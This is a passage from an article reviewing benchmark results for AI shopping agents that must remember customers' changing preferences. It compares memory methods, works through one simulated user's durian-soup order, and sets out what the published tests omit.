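|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% / 33.7% | 45.4% / 25.9% | 43.0% / 29.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 47.4% / 27.0% | 42.8% / 22.5% | 33.9% / 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% / 29.5% | 44.9% / 25.5% | 43.0% / 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% / 22.6% | 42.1% / 20.4% | 41.0% / 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% / 10.9% | 37.8% / 13.8% | 32.0% / 10.9% |

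Claude Opus 4.6 scored best on both measures, but it succeeded in all four runs on only a third of the tasks. If its runs had been independent and all the tasks equally hard, that share would have been about 6%. It succeeded at least once on 66.4% of tasks, so it always completed about a third of them, sometimes completed another third and never completed the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks it sometimes completed.

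#### Full history, written memory and retrieval

The agent-written memory is a summary that the model rewrites after each batch of events. This summary and retrieval each give the agent at most about 4,100 tokens, so neither has much more space than the other.

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models do worse with a memory system than with the full history. Their results support this for retrieval, which lowered the average in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting, but the agent-written summary raised it in 14 of the 27, mostly with weaker models. Of the nine combinations that averaged above 40% with the full history, eight did worse with the summary. A builder who uses a strong model should be cautious about compressing the records, while a weaker model may benefit from a shorter text.

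The choice between the two memory systems depends on whether the shop values a higher average or more consistent results. The summary had a higher average than retrieval in 23 of the 27 combinations, but in 25 of them retrieval had more tasks that it completed in all four runs. Rewritten summaries produced similarly uneven results in the HabitusMem tests. For a weekly grocery order, retrieval could be the better choice because it is more consistent, despite its lower average.

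#### Where the agents went wrong

Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the failures of two DeepSeek models into tool errors and preference errors. The newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made fewer tool errors than DeepSeek-R1, and most of the failures involved preferences. The agents either inferred the wrong preference or ignored the right one, often by choosing a popular or highly rated item. The exact proportions matter less than the overall pattern because a language model did the sorting.

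Even when Chen and colleagues gave the models the true preferences, the models still failed about half the tasks. The DeepSeek models scored 52.7% and the Claude models 51.2%. Agents in EComAgentBench had the same difficulty.

Tasks that required the agent to notice missing information were much harder. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks and 46.0% on personalization, while the DeepSeek models averaged 27.8% and 44.1%. Performance also tended to fall over a user's first ten tasks as the history grew and the preferences changed. A short trial with new customers could therefore overstate how well an agent will perform after a year.

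### A customer whose diet changes

One of the 56 users, a 26-year-old office worker in the Chinese city of Jinzhou, shows how these problems combine. In March 2027 on the benchmark's calendar, she gives up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes. That summer she says she loves durian, and late in the year she stops eating pork.

In September she asks for a Cantonese sweet soup at room temperature, delivered to her home. Two of the task's seven criteria appear only in her records: the soup must contain durian, and the shop must be rated at least 4.3. Of the 42 shops, one rated 5.0 and another rated 4.0 sell a durian soup with the same name.

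When the agent had the full history or the agent-written summary, which listed the rating as a firm limit, it compared shop ratings and ordered from the first shop. With retrieval, it found that she likes durian but not that she avoids low-rated shops. It ordered from the second shop without looking up its rating, so the task failed.

Her other tasks show why similarity search struggles with a changing diet:

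| Time | What she wants now | What retrieval returned |
|---|---|---|
| June | Light Cantonese food | Spicy orders from 2026 |
| September | Light food, durian, well-rated shops | A spicy order from 2023 and a recent remark about durian, but no rating limit |
| December | No pork | Old pork orders, but not the change, because the request was about scissors |

The summary recorded each change and kept the rating limit throughout. Over her 20 tasks, the agent's average reward was 0.18 higher with the summary than with retrieval. She is a favorable example, since the average difference for most models was much smaller.

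The soup task also shows how a benchmark can be stricter than a customer. In the run with the summary, the agent offered three shops and the simulated user replied that any of them would be fine. If the agent had then ordered the ginger milk from the second shop, it would still have failed the task because the order contained no durian.

### Scores for newer models

The paper covers 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The *VitaBench 2.0* leaderboard, last updated in May 2026, lists the same models, so it has no scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

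*Macaron-V1* (2026) retested models on VitaBench 2.0 with agent-written memory, but ran each user's tasks only once. Its results aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's four-run averages, and they can't show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task.

For newer models, the best available evidence comes from related tests. Claude Opus 5 got 47.7% of tasks fully right in iPrefBench, which suggests the problem remains. But iPrefBench uses phone apps and a different user, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5 would beat Opus 4.6's 50.3% on VitaBench 2.0.

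### What the published tests leave out

None of these tests follows a real household. VitaBench 2.0 has invented users, PERMA has ten simulated ones, and iPrefBench has one fictional person. *APeB* (2026) gets closer because it takes its cases from a content platform where people also shop, and includes a history of the products, videos and livestreams each user interacted with. A shop could go further by asking a few dozen volunteer households to label their past orders, including which person each order was for.

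The tests also lack real gift purchases. VitaBench 2.0 includes orders placed for other people among its misleading events, but its scores don't show how often agents mistook these orders for evidence of the user's own taste. The writer of an invented purchase history decides how obvious each gift is, and a test built only from orders with gift messages would be too easy.

The tests also don't account for how much money a mistake costs. In VitaBench 2.0's histories, the average travel booking costs about 28 times as much as the average delivery order, but a failed booking counts the same as a failed delivery order. A shop should report both the number of wrong fills and the money customers lost to them, including return postage and the price of anything they couldn't send back.

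Finally, these tests end before the customer has used the purchase. VitaBench 2.0's judge applies fixed criteria even when the simulated customer says that a smaller quantity or a later delivery is fine. Real customers may approve shoes in the cart and return them a week later, or receive the wrong coffee and decide that they prefer it. To measure such changes of mind, a shop would have to contact a random sample of customers a few weeks after delivery, including those who returned nothing, and ask whether they would want the agent to make the same choice again.
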